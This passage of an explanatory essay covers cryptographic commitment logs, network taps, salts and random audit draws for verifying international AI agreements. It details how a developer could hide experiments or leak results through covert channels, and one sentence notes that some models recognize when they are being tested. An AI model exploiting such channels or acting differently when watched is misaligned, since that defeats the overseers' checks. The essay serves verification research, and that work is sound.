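A chatbot's reply or an agent's transcript has far more possible values than a job record. Both consist of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tokens an attacker could guess from a single hash. In the paper's design, a network tap sends the verifier hashes, including those of the replies that the data center streams to customers.

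In the worst case, each token travels alone in a standard wrapper of about 200 bytes, and the tap hashes each wrapper separately. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could hash every possible wrapper in advance and read the reply by looking up each hash.

Hashing several tokens together makes this harder, because n tokens from a vocabulary of V can form Vⁿ sequences. Cankaya and colleagues imagine an attacker with one specialized chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, a rate they take from Bitcoin mining. In a month it computes 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes, so the longest sequence it can search completely is

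n = log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log(200,000) ≈ 3.9 tokens

A thousand such chips would raise this only to 4.5. But most sequences of tokens are nonsense, and an attacker can skip them. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow at each step, one chip could try every plausible sequence of about 7 tokens in a month. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least 10 tokens into each wrapper. Alternatively, the tap could compute each hash over a longer stretch of traffic, such as 100 network frames.

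Whether the suggested 10 tokens are enough depends on how predictable the text is. One chip can compute about 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, which covers 68.8 bits of entropy. A choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens has 10 bits. If real text has only 2 bits per token, a month of hashing covers about 34 tokens. A 10-token wrapper would then hold about 20 bits, and the chip could try all of the roughly one million possibilities in about five nanoseconds.

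Measurements suggest that 2 bits per token is a reasonable figure. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) estimates 2.56 nats per token for English text, or about 3.7 bits. AI-written text is more predictable. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed real conversations between users and language models. They used a small language model, Mistral-7B, to predict each token and gave likelier tokens shorter codes, so more predictable text compressed to a smaller size. The conversations shrank to 18 percent of the size they would have if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, and to 9 percent after the model was trained further on conversations about the same topic. Mistral-7B's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, or 15 bits per token, so these results correspond to about 2.7 and 1.35 bits per token.

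| Assumption about the text | Bits per token | Tokens covered in a month by one chip |
|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 tokens equally likely | 17.6 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 plausible tokens at each step | 10 | 7 |
| English text (*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*) | 3.7 | 19 |
| AI conversations, general predictor (Rinberg and colleagues) | 2.7 | 25 |
| Round figure | 2 | 34 |
| AI conversations, predictor trained on the topic (Rinberg and colleagues) | 1.35 | 51 |

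Hashing 100 frames together makes guessing harder. With one token per frame and 2 bits per token, each hash covers 200 bits, too many for any attacker to search. But Rinberg and colleagues report a ratio of 5 percent, or about 0.75 bits per token, for role-play and fiction, the most predictable topic they tested. A hundred such tokens have 75 bits, which is less than the 78.8 bits an attacker with 1,000 chips could search in a month.

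Individual passages can be far more predictable than these averages. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the model Qwen3-8B's uncertainty at each of more than a million tokens as it worked through competition mathematics problems. At about half of the tokens, the entropy was below 0.01 nats, so the next token was practically certain. Only a fifth had more than 0.672 nats, or about 1 bit. The most predictable tokens were often word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas, which are also common in the logs of agents that write software. These figures apply to an attacker who has the same model and can see the question and all earlier tokens. An attacker who lacked these would face more uncertainty.

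An attacker must also generate likely sentences before hashing them, and running a language model takes much longer than computing a hash. Elsewhere in their paper, Cankaya and colleagues assume that a cluster of 100,000 chips generates 200 million tokens a second, or 5.2 × 10¹⁴ a month. If each candidate took as much work as generating one token, the cluster could try 5.2 × 10¹⁴ candidates a month, a millionth of the hashing chip's 5.2 × 10²⁰. That is still enough to search 49 bits, or about 24 tokens at 2 bits each, so 10 tokens would be too few even against this slower attack.

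According to Cankaya and colleagues, an attacker who doesn't know the timestamps in the hashed wrappers cannot carry out the attack at all. But the timestamp in their sample wrapper counts whole seconds, and the verifier receives the hashes almost immediately. If a reply could have started at any time in the past five minutes, there are only 300 timestamps to try, which add about 8 bits of uncertainty, the equivalent of four tokens. A long random identifier in the wrapper would protect much better, provided the verifier hadn't already seen it in another wrapper from the same reply.

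Unless the hashes are salted, an attacker doesn't need to know which ones are worth a month of work, because they can compare each guess with every hash in the log in a single search.

A verifier's tap cannot simply add a secret salt, since the verifier would know it, but the prover's own logging software can.

### A fresh secret salt for every entry

If the prover's software draws a new random salt for each entry, an attacker has to guess the salt as well as the entry. A 128-bit salt has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. The hypothetical chip would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ years to try them all, even if the attacker knew that the entry was either "idle" or "busy".

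OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* says that under RFC 9901, a standard for digital credentials whose holders can reveal one field at a time, salts must be unpredictable, contain at least 128 bits of entropy and never be reused. It gives the example of a hidden age between 18 and 100, which an attacker could find in at most 83 guesses without a salt. *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (2017), a critique of how the UK's Office for National Statistics hashed people's details, puts the minimum at 112 bits.

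There are two reasons to use 256-bit salts instead of 128-bit ones in a log that must stay secret for decades. If the log contains four billion identical entries, such as "idle", an attacker can test each guessed salt against all of them at once, which reduces the protection by 32 bits. A large quantum computer could also, in principle, search 2¹²⁸ salts in about 2⁶⁴ steps. The longer salts add only 16 megabytes per million entries.

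The salt in a commitment has to stay secret until the prover opens the entry. This differs from password storage, where websites store each password's salt openly beside its hash, as *Hash chaining degrades security at Facebook* (2025) explains. An open salt prevents an attacker from using one table of guesses against every user, but it doesn't stop the attacker from guessing one user's password. If the developer published its salts in this way, the verifier would need 14 milliseconds for each job record and could recover a million of them in less than four hours. The daily freshness number described earlier cannot replace the secret salt, because the verifier knows that number.

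A deliberately slow hash function also makes guessing harder. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes using one for AI tests on dangerous research, where the test's creators would publish the answers only as hashes. Such functions need a lot of computation or memory, so even specialized chips gain less from trying many guesses in parallel. If each hash took a second, one processor would need 160 days to try the 13,824,000 job records, but a thousand processors would need less than four hours. The developer would also need more than 11 days of processor time to hash a million of its own entries. Adding a random salt protects entries far better and takes almost no computation.

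### Why one salt for the whole log fails

Using one secret salt for all of a day's entries protects them only until the first challenge. To open entry 20,391, the developer has to reveal the salt, and the verifier can then try all 13,824,000 candidates against any other job record from that day whose hash it holds.

A shared salt leaks information even before that. Identical entries produce identical hashes, so a verifier with the hashes can see that the same job ran 40 times without knowing what the job was. If one of the 40 entries is later opened, the verifier knows what the other 39 say without guessing.

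Salts that follow a pattern can also be guessed. If the salt increases by one with each entry, opening one entry reveals all the salts. If the software computes salts from the time of day, the verifier can try every possible time.

The prover can still avoid storing a separate random number for each entry by computing the salts from a secret key. For entry i on a given day, with a key K of 256 random bits,

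saltᵢ = HMAC(K, date, i)

HMAC is a standard way of hashing data together with a secret key. When the developer opens entry 20,391, the verifier learns that entry's salt, which is one HMAC output. The verifier would need the key K to compute the salt for entry 20,417, and nobody knows a faster way to find K from HMAC outputs than trying the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. The verifier can check an opening without knowing how the developer chose the salt.

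If K leaks, though, so does every salt, and a thief who has the hashes could start guessing entries from the entire life of the agreement. Drawing a new random key each day limits the damage from a leaked key to one day's entries, and a year's keys fit in less than 12 kilobytes. The developer could move each key to offline storage after midnight and bring it back only for a challenge. Losing a key would make it impossible to open any entry from that day, so the developer needs backups in more than one place.

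Generating each salt separately at random and storing it removes this single point of failure. For a million entries a day, 32-byte salts take up about 12 gigabytes a year, which is very little compared with the entries themselves. The main advantage of derived salts is that a few keys are easier to guard than a large database.

### What an opening reveals about other entries

Even without salts, entries are hard to guess from the daily root alone. The root depends on all of them, so a verifier would have to guess the whole log at once. Unsalted entries become easier to guess after the first opening, because an inclusion proof contains the hash of a neighboring leaf, and the verifier can test guesses for that one entry against it.

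In the four-job example earlier, the proof for entry 3 included the hash of leaf 4, a job of 9 chip-hours. Without a salt, the toy function would hash that job to 59 × 9 = 531. The verifier could try 1 chip-hour, then 2, and so on, and find the match at 9. With the salt, the leaf's hash was 377. A job of 9 chip-hours and the salt 158 give that value, but so do a job of 10 chip-hours and the salt 751. For every possible number of chip-hours, exactly one salt from 0 to 999 gives 377, so the verifier learns nothing about the job.

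In a larger log, a proof can expose more than the immediate neighbor, because the next hash in it covers two more entries. If these are independent job records, there are 1.9 × 10¹⁴ possible pairs, which take a little over two days to try at a billion hashes a second. The hash after that covers four entries, which have too many combinations to search.

But neighboring jobs are often related. Suppose the four jobs belong to the same project, use the same model and started in the same hour as the opened entry. Only the job type, cluster size and outcome remain unknown, which leaves 8 × 12 × 3 = 288 candidates for each job. The four jobs together have about 6.9 billion possible combinations, which take seven seconds to search. Opening one unsalted record would therefore, in effect, disclose the other seven as well.

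Empty leaves need salts too. In a log arranged by machine and hour, all unsalted idle leaves would share one hash, all pairs of idle leaves would share another, and so on up the tree. The verifier could compute these hashes in advance, one for each of the 18 levels, and recognize any idle block whose hash appeared in an inclusion proof. A few openings could reveal when large parts of the cluster were idle. In the North Korean map grid, places without a site need salts for the same reason. So does any padding the prover adds to hide the size of its log, since the verifier could otherwise recognize the padding and subtract it.

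### Counts and timing

Salts hide what an entry contains, but the verifier can still learn how many entries there are and when the developer committed to them. If the developer sends each hash as soon as an agent acts, the verifier can see in real time when the laboratory is busy or quiet, including any surge in activity before a new model. A network tap that produces a hash for every fixed amount of traffic reveals the same pattern. Sending one root a day hides the pattern within the day but gives the developer more time to alter entries before committing to them.

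Opened entries also give clues about the secret ones. Entry 20,391 is from 01:52 and entry 20,417 is from 02:10, so a verifier that has opened both knows that the developer logged 26 entries in 18 minutes. With enough such pairs, it can estimate how busy the laboratory was at different times. The developer can prevent this by shuffling each day's entries before building the tree, but then the verifier can no longer pick out a particular hour by its position in the log.

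Padding the tree to an agreed size hides the daily total. The IETF's RFC 9901 covers a similar measure for credentials, called decoy digests, which are extra hashes that don't correspond to any real field. Padding needs little storage if the developer derives the salts from a key, and computing the extra hashes takes seconds. The padding should be scattered among the real entries, because if it all came at the end, opening a few entries would show where the real log stopped.

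The main drawback of padding is that it wastes challenges. If the developer has 300,000 real entries and pads the tree to 1,048,576 leaves, about 71 percent of randomly chosen leaves are padding, and the verifier needs about 3.5 times as many openings to see the same number of real entries. The openings also gradually reveal the number of real entries, which the padding was meant to hide. If 29 of 100 random leaves are real, the verifier can estimate that the log holds roughly 200,000 to 400,000 real entries.

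Including more data in each hash makes guessing harder and saves storage. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, hashing every network frame separately in a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 200 petabytes of hashes a year. Hashing 100 frames at a time would reduce this to 2 petabytes.

With larger batches, however, the prover must open more data per challenge. Cankaya and colleagues describe a case where each hash covers 150 frames, with one token per frame, and two customers receive replies of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the prover must send both customers' prompts and the covered parts of their replies to the verification facility, even if the verifier has a question about only one customer.

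## Does a commitment show that the log is true and complete?

A commitment shows only that the log has not changed since the prover published the log's root. It cannot show that the entries were true when the prover wrote them, or that the prover logged everything its machines did. The verifier needs other evidence for that, such as a second record from a device the prover doesn't control, a re-run of the job, or an account from someone who was there.

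Entry 20,417 records the 6.5-hour job on 64 chips. If the developer edits the entry in June, the opening fails because it no longer matches the commitment. But if the developer wrote a false entry on the night of the job, recording a test of a new training method as work for an insurance customer, the opening still succeeds, and if the developer never logged the job, there is no entry to open.

The log's other safeguards don't show that it is true and complete either. The signed count fixes how many leaves the tree has, which may differ from how many jobs ran. A consistency proof shows that nobody removed an old entry, but it can't detect an entry that was never added. Witnesses countersign roots without reading any entries, so they would countersign the roots of a consistent log even if its entries were false.

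Cryptographers face the same problem when they design proofs about a single AI computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover runs a neural network and commits to the trace, meaning the values its neurons took during the run. The paper warns that an adversarial prover generates this commitment itself, so it may not cover the real computation. The verifier therefore runs a separate test, in which the prover must use the committed values to answer queries about the model and the trace.

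Certificate Transparency relies on browsers to keep its logs complete. They reject a certificate that hasn't appeared in the required logs, so a certificate authority gains little by leaving one out. An AI developer, in contrast, can learn from an unlogged experiment without showing it to anyone.

### Who writes the record

How much a verifier can trust a log entry depends on what recorded it. The simplest recorder is the developer's own software, which can log everything an agent does, including its stated purpose. But the developer controls the code and could make it log events that never happened.

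In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed having the chips make part of the record. Their firmware would occasionally store a hash of the model weights in memory, and inspectors who later examined a sample of chips could check whether the declared training runs explained those hashes. The developer could no longer simply type in a false record, but both sides would have to trust the chips. Cankaya considers such trust close to impossible between rival states. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of impurities in its silicon, which adds no circuitry and is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

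A network tap avoids relying on the developer's software or on the AI chips, because it records the traffic on the cables.

| Who writes the record | What the record covers | Who could falsify it | Who knows the salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's software | Any activity, in as much detail as the developer likes | The developer | The developer |
| The chip's firmware | Model weights held on that chip | Anyone who can tamper with the chip or its firmware | Little need for one, since nobody can guess billions of secret weights |
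| A network tap | Traffic across a boundary, in arbitrary slices | Neither side unnoticed, if the cross-checks work | The published design has no salt |

### How a tap can work without trust

Cankaya and colleagues designed their tap, the Secure Gateway Device, for the point where a data center connects to the outside world. A gateway at the edge of the facility decrypts incoming traffic. The tap sits behind that gateway and handles the plaintext as follows.

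1. It overwrites the free fields in each packet's header, where somebody could hide a message, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
2. It hashes the payloads, which are the actual contents of the packets, in groups of an agreed size.
3. It sends out the hashes and nothing else.
4. An optical splitter copies the outgoing hashes to the prover, who recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic.
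5. A device belonging to the prover forwards the hashes at its own pace, which removes any signal hidden in their timing. Another splitter lets the verifier's equipment check that the prover forwarded them unaltered.

A splitter is a passive component that sends the light from one fiber into two. In the simplest version, a manufacturer fuses two glass fibers together, and an inspector can examine the joint under a microscope. The splitter contains no logic to sabotage. The verifier relies on its own hashing device, the prover relies on its own forwarding device, and each party monitors the other's output.

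The random values for the packet headers come from a coin-flip protocol, which also uses commitments. Each side's device commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

The prover could still try to drop hashes before they reach the verifier. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign roots covering all their hashes so far, which would reveal any missing hashes. The verifier would also notice if a tap stopped sending hashes.

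*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps inside the data center, on the connections of every AI chip or every server, that log random samples of the data going in and out. The verifier then compares the samples with the code that the prover declared. These taps would catch activity that never leaves the building, but they cost more than taps at the boundary. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya puts the upfront cost of boundary taps below 0.01 percent of the data center's cost, and that of optical taps on internal traffic at roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $10 billion data center, that is less than $1 million for boundary taps and roughly $20 million to $150 million for internal ones.

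These designs are not yet working equipment. Cankaya and colleagues write that "empirical validation of the setup is still required". Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They note that others have built fast versions of the individual parts, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The engineering company Amodo Design is investigating whether passive splitters work at the speeds of a data center's internal network.

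### What the manifest adds

Because the tap cuts the traffic into arbitrary slices, the verifier needs the manifest to connect them to jobs. Cankaya proposes two versions. The public version labels ranges of hashes coarsely, for example one as a reply to a prompt and the next as a file download. The private version can hold the tokens and intermediate values from the computation, and the prover reveals it only to the auditing environment.

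The prover writes both versions, so a label is only the prover's claim. It is useful because the prover has to reconcile it with hashes from someone else's device. If the verifier challenges the range labeled as a file download, the auditing environment reassembles the packets and looks for the file, so a false label goes undetected only until someone challenges it.

For entry 20,417, the manifest might state that certain slices before 02:10 contain the customer's incoming training data and that later slices contain the outgoing finished model, S-9. The tap at the boundary would have recorded little about the 6.5 hours in between.

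### Re-running a job

The auditing environment can partly fill that gap by rerunning the computation. If the declared program, model and data produce the output that the tap hashed, the entry's technical claims are probably true.

This is harder than it sounds because two honest runs of the same AI computation can give slightly different results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model does a vast number of such additions, spread over many processors, so their order can vary between runs. The small differences that result can change which word the model picks, which can change the rest of the reply.

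Cankaya argues that the prover can make exact repetition possible by recording a short list of facts:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- how the work was divided between chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, which is how many requests the chips processed together

During normal service, only the batch size, a single whole number, keeps changing. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition with a small language model, Qwen3 4B, using software that imitates the original chip's rounding. The software is a proof of concept and not yet efficient.

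For the re-run, the verifier may have to borrow fast AI chips that it doesn't trust. Cankaya proposes giving those chips the inputs but not the claimed output, so that a sabotaged chip can't copy the expected answer. A small device that the verifier trusts then compares the chips' output with the claimed one.

Repeating a long training job takes a lot of compute. Entry 20,417 would take another 416 chip-hours to repeat in full. If the developer had committed to a copy of the model every ten minutes, the job would be split into 39 stretches, and the verifier could re-run any one of them in about 11 chip-hours. The verifier would start from one saved copy and check that the re-run produces the next. This is an illustration. Cankaya's demonstration covered a model producing text, which is a simpler case than training on 64 chips.

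Even when a re-run matches the log, the entry may be wrong. Two slightly different computations can produce the same words, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement could also require hashes of intermediate values. A re-run also can't check fields that don't describe the computation. It can confirm that train.py turned model M-4 and a particular dataset into S-9, but not that an insurance company ordered the work. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect, because the auditing environment must determine what the text or code was for. For entry 20,417, inspectors might do better to ask for the customer's contract.

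### Who holds the salt?

Who writes the record also determines who can keep it secret. A developer that writes its own log can give every entry a secret salt, but it can also invent entries. A tap hashes real traffic, but salting the hashes would not hide that traffic from a verifier that knows the salt.

Cankaya and colleagues rely on unpredictable details in the traffic and on hashing more data at once, rather than on a salt. These methods have the weaknesses described earlier. The nearest they come to a secret salt is a variant for data centers that keep traffic encrypted internally, in which the tap hashes the encrypted data and the prover stores the keys along with the plaintext. An outsider who guesses the plaintext correctly still can't compute the hash without the key.

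This variant has two problems. The first, identified by Cankaya and colleagues, is that a prover who chooses keys freely could hide messages in the choice. They suggest that the two sides draw the keys by coin flip, but then the verifier's device learns the keys too, and secrecy depends on preventing it from passing them on. The second problem is that several common encryption methods let someone carefully prepare a ciphertext that decrypts to one message with one key and a different message with another. The tap's hash would fix the ciphertext, but the prover could still choose which message to produce.

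The prover could prevent this by committing to its keys before the traffic flows. The same idea would provide a secret salt for a plaintext tap. The following scheme is an inference from the design by Cankaya and colleagues, who do not propose it themselves.

1. Before midnight, the prover draws a random key K and sends the verifier a commitment to it, H(r, K), where r is another secret random number.
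2. The prover loads K and r into the tap, which checks them against the commitment.
3. For slice number i, the tap computes saltᵢ = HMAC(K, date, i) and sends out H(saltᵢ, payloadᵢ).
4. The prover, who knows K, recomputes each hash and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
5. When the verifier challenges a slice, the prover reveals that slice and its salt to the auditing environment.

The tap already handles the plaintext, so giving it the key K reveals nothing new to it. The verifier outside the building receives hashes whose inputs it can't guess. If an opening later fails, the prover can't blame a key mix-up, because the tap checked K at the start.

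The main danger is that the verifier's device might leak K through deliberate faults. Cankaya notes that each fault can leak one bit. A fault could leak more if the verifier can see where it occurred. Choosing one hash out of a million to spoil conveys about 20 bits, so 13 faults would be enough to leak a 256-bit key. The prover would notice every fault. A new key each day and a limit of two or three faults before an inspection would probably contain the problem, but this needs testing before anyone relies on it.

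The two kinds of record also work well together. The developer keeps a detailed log with secret salts, and the tap independently records what crosses the boundary. An invented entry would then have to match traffic that the developer couldn't change afterward. Cankaya asks for the same consistency between the manifest and the tap's hashes. Entries about internal activity, such as the eleven lines R-12 edited at 01:52, would still rest mostly on the developer's word.

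### Looking for missing entries

A verifier can look for missing entries by checking whether the log accounts for all the chips' time. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, and so 240,000 chip-hours a day. The logged jobs add up to 225,000 chip-hours, and the log lists another 12,000 as idle. The remaining 3,000 could hold seven jobs the size of entry 20,417, and the developer has to explain them.

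The developer could hide such a gap by exaggerating how much work the logged jobs required. Re-running some of those jobs would help, because it shows how much work they needed. Cankaya proposes comparing a simulation of the hardware with the hardware's actual output, and says that others are still working on this kind of accounting. Cankaya and colleagues expect that after enough successful re-runs, the verifier can be confident that the cluster had no time or spare capacity for hidden work.

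I would be more cautious about small experiments. Eight chips running all day use 192 chip-hours, or 0.08 percent of this cluster's daily capacity. An accounting error of just 1 percent could hide 12 such experiments a day.

A hidden program needs somewhere to keep its data, so the verifier can also check a machine's unused memory by having the prover fill it with random data and then asking for random pieces back. If the answers are correct and fast enough, little room remains for anything else. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports on Amodo Design's initial experiments with this method. Wiping a GB200, a current type of AI server hardware, would take about 24 hours because its disks are slow to write. Without the disks, the estimate falls to about 43 minutes. A 24-hour wipe is too slow for a daily check, so the method probably suits machines without disks of their own.

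All of this assumes that data can leave only through the tapped cables. Cankaya would therefore have guards or sensors monitor who enters the building, what equipment they touch, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. The goal is to keep secret communication below a few kilobits per second, since stopping it entirely is unrealistic.

That is a reasonable goal if the secret is a large model, but research results can be tiny. The eleven lines in entry 20,391 are perhaps 660 characters, or 5,280 bits. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one of the smaller channels their tap leaves open could carry about a kilobit a day, enough to get those lines out in less than a week. The largest channel, which exploits the leftover randomness in AI outputs, could in the worst case carry 40 megabits per second from a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to get a one-terabyte model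 out in under three days. Exact re-running could shrink that channel toward zero. But a tap at the boundary mainly stops results from leaving and does not prevent a secret experiment inside, so Cankaya and colleagues want separate checks on how the chips are used.

People can report activity that no device recorded. Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to find covert projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests interviewing researchers and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A tip about a particular machine and hour is easiest to follow up if the log is organized by machine and hour.

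Another check is to compare the developer's products with its log. If a new model is much better than its logged training can explain, something may be missing from the log. Scher treats this as a reason to investigate, not as proof, because researchers can't yet reliably predict how capable a training run will make a model, and some models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

### Records on request or resident auditors?

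These gaps help explain why Scher rates records on request as weaker evidence than resident auditors, even though requesting records would be easier to introduce and probably more palatable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector on site can notice a project that the company left out of its records, which someone reading only those records would miss.

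Early commitment stops the company from tailoring its records to the verifier's question, but it doesn't reveal a project that was left out of them. Scher suggests comparing the records with things outsiders can verify, such as product releases, and a tap would add another independent source. A developer that refuses resident auditors might accept that combination, though the verifier would still learn less than from a person who can walk around and ask questions.

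### Data centers that write no log

None of these checks covers a data center that the verifier doesn't know about, because it has no tap, manifest or declared chip-hours, and its owner publishes no roots. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing power from their design's scope. Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge in verifying research restrictions, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world.

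The problem grows as AI systems improve. Today a secret project needs both chips and scarce human experts, who may reveal it. Scher argues that chips will be enough once AI systems can do the research themselves. An AI agreement could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. But no state has ever requested such an inspection under the convention, and inspectors would first need to know where to go.

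A log at the declared sites can still make a secret laboratory less useful. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a cheater with a few hidden chips will want to test its discoveries on a big cluster, which is the kind the verifier is most likely to know about. If inspectors review the training code there for undeclared methods, they may discover the hidden research when the developer tries to use it. A state with a large enough secret data center could avoid this risk by running the tests there.

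## Who picks the entries that are opened?

A random draw that nobody can predict, rather than either side, should choose most of the entries after the prover has committed to the log. The verifier also needs a smaller number of challenges that it can aim at particular records for a stated reason, because a random draw will almost never include one suspicious entry in a million. No AI agreement has had to settle this question, so the case for this arrangement rests on cryptography, probability and proposals for nuclear arms control.

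| Who picks | What a dishonest prover gains | What a dishonest verifier gains |
|---|---|---|
| The prover | It shows only clean entries | Nothing |
| The verifier | Little, unless it can guess the verifier's habits | It opens the most valuable secrets |
| A neutral body | Advance notice of the picks, if it can bribe or hack the body | Influence over the picks, by the same means |
| A joint random draw | Nothing, if it cannot repeat the draw | Nothing, if it cannot repeat the draw |
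| A random draw plus challenges for stated cause | Some idea of what the verifier suspects | A few entries of its choice |

### When one party chooses

Suppose a log has a million entries, and 1 percent of them record forbidden research. If the prover picks the 300 entries to be inspected, it can take them all from the other 990,000 and pass every time.

In the nuclear design by Philippe and colleagues, North Korea might also want to set the order of inspections, perhaps starting with sites that are less sensitive or that the United States already knows about. The design can tolerate this because North Korea would eventually reveal every site, so its preference would mainly slow the inspectors down. An AI verifier would open only a tiny fraction of the log, such as 300 of a million entries, so a prover that set the order would also decide which entries are never read.

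A right to withhold a few entries, for example on national-security grounds, does almost as much damage. Suppose the draw picks 310 entries and the prover may withhold up to ten. The draw will include about three bad entries on average, and more than 99.9 percent of draws will include ten or fewer, so the prover can nearly always withhold every bad entry.

A verifier that can choose entries freely might demand the eleven lines in entry 20,391 because they are worth copying, even if it has no reason to think they broke the rules. The auditing environment should release only an agreed result, but Cankaya notes that it contains programmable machines under the verifier's control, and that a leak of even a few bits could matter. If there is a leak, a verifier that picks the entries can use it to learn about the most valuable secrets.

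Choosing entries freely also has drawbacks for an honest verifier. If the verifier always opens the largest jobs, the prover will notice and split a forbidden experiment into small jobs. Each request gives the prover a hint about what the verifier suspects.

A neutral body, such as an international secretariat, could pick the entries for both sides. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, object that outsiders must then trust a single organization not to collude or make mistakes. A prover that had hacked the secretariat could learn before midnight which positions it would pick and put harmless entries there. A neutral body may be more useful for judging the reasons behind a targeted challenge, which a random draw cannot do.

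### Flipping a coin together

The coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues use to fill packet headers can also choose log entries, in five steps.

1. The prover sends the verifier the root of the log.
2. Each party secretly draws a 256-bit random number. The prover draws a and sends H("prover", a). The verifier draws b and sends H("verifier", b).
3. Once both hashes have arrived, each party reveals its number, and the other checks it against the hash.
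4. Both parties compute a XOR b, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.
5. An agreed program turns the result into positions in the log, and the prover opens the entries at those positions.

With four-bit numbers, the XOR of 1011 and 0110 is 1101, or 13, so the prover would open entry 13. As long as one party draws its number at random and keeps it secret until both have committed, every result is equally likely, whatever the other party does.

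Without the names in the hashes, the prover could wait for the verifier's hash, send back a copy, and later reveal the verifier's number as its own. The XOR of two equal numbers is zero, so the prover would know the result before it wrote the log.

Whoever reveals last still has an advantage. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) describes how Alice can wait for Bob to publish his number, work out the result, and then decide whether she likes it. A prover in her position might see that the draw had selected entry 20,391 and report a computer failure. If 1 percent of entries are bad and 300 are opened, about one draw in 20 misses every bad entry. If each reported failure led to a new draw, the prover would have a better-than-even chance of getting a draw with no bad entries within 14 attempts.

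Refusing to reveal therefore has to count as a failed challenge. A verifier that refuses must also face a penalty, such as losing its openings for that period. Otherwise, it could keep abandoning draws until one selected an entry it wanted.

An honest party may lose its number in a computer failure, so it needs a way to recover it. Each side could leave a sealed copy with a third party. The 2019 paper proposes a "Merlin chain", which lets participants commit credibly to being able to recover a lost number. *Towards Privacy-assured and Lightweight On-chain Auditing of Decentralized Storage* (2020) points to another remedy, the verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a long time even on fast hardware. Nobody can learn its result until the deadline for revealing has passed.

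### Waiting for a public number

With a randomness beacon, neither party contributes a number, so neither can gain by revealing last. The agreement names the beacon and the time in advance. For example, the prover might have to send each day's root by midnight, and the number that the beacon publishes at 1 a.m. would pick the entries. If R is that number and N is the signed count of entries, a simple rule is

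seed = H(root, R)

positionᵢ = H(seed, i) mod N

for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, skipping repeats, until the program has chosen 300 positions. "Mod N" means the remainder after division by N, which gives a position from 0 to N − 1. Anyone with the root, the count and the beacon's number can check the draw.

Karamuk and colleagues built NoCherry on this principle. It lets the owner of a private dataset, such as secret test questions for AI models, prove that the owner did not handpick the sample shown to auditors. The owner registers hashes of all the items with several independent servers. About three to six seconds later, a number from the beacon drand determines the sample. The League of Entropy runs drand jointly, and nobody can predict its numbers unless a threshold number of its operators collude.

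Because the wait was short, network delays could lead two servers to pick different samples if each used the next beacon number after a submission arrived. Karamuk and colleagues solved this by having the owner sign a statement of which beacon round will count. A server that receives the submission too late must reject it rather than use a later round. In 630 trials on a local test setup, no two servers that accepted the same submission disagreed about the round. A daily log could avoid most of this problem by leaving an hour between the root and the draw.

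Election officials face a similar task in risk-limiting audits, where they check a random sample of ballots after a vote. Karamuk and colleagues explain that officials first fix the list of ballots, then draw the sample from a public seed. They describe one version of their own method as the same procedure with a beacon in place of dice.

Rival states would need a beacon that neither controls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one, but China might suspect it of giving American laboratories the numbers early. A laboratory that knew the 1 a.m. number before midnight could keep altering its log until the draw selected only clean entries. Both parties could also commit to numbers of their own before midnight and combine them with the beacon's. A corrupt beacon operator then couldn't foresee the draw without help from both parties, but they would again need the rule against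 refusing to reveal their numbers.

### How UNIDIR would choose a missile silo

In 2025 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a proposal to use public random numbers to choose which missile silos to check. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig imagine a state with 300 silos that promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. Every six months it would use commercial satellite images, rather than foreign inspectors, to show that one silo was empty.

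1. The state publishes a list of all 300 silos and their coordinates.
2. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos, adds a random number to each entry, and publishes the 200 hashes.
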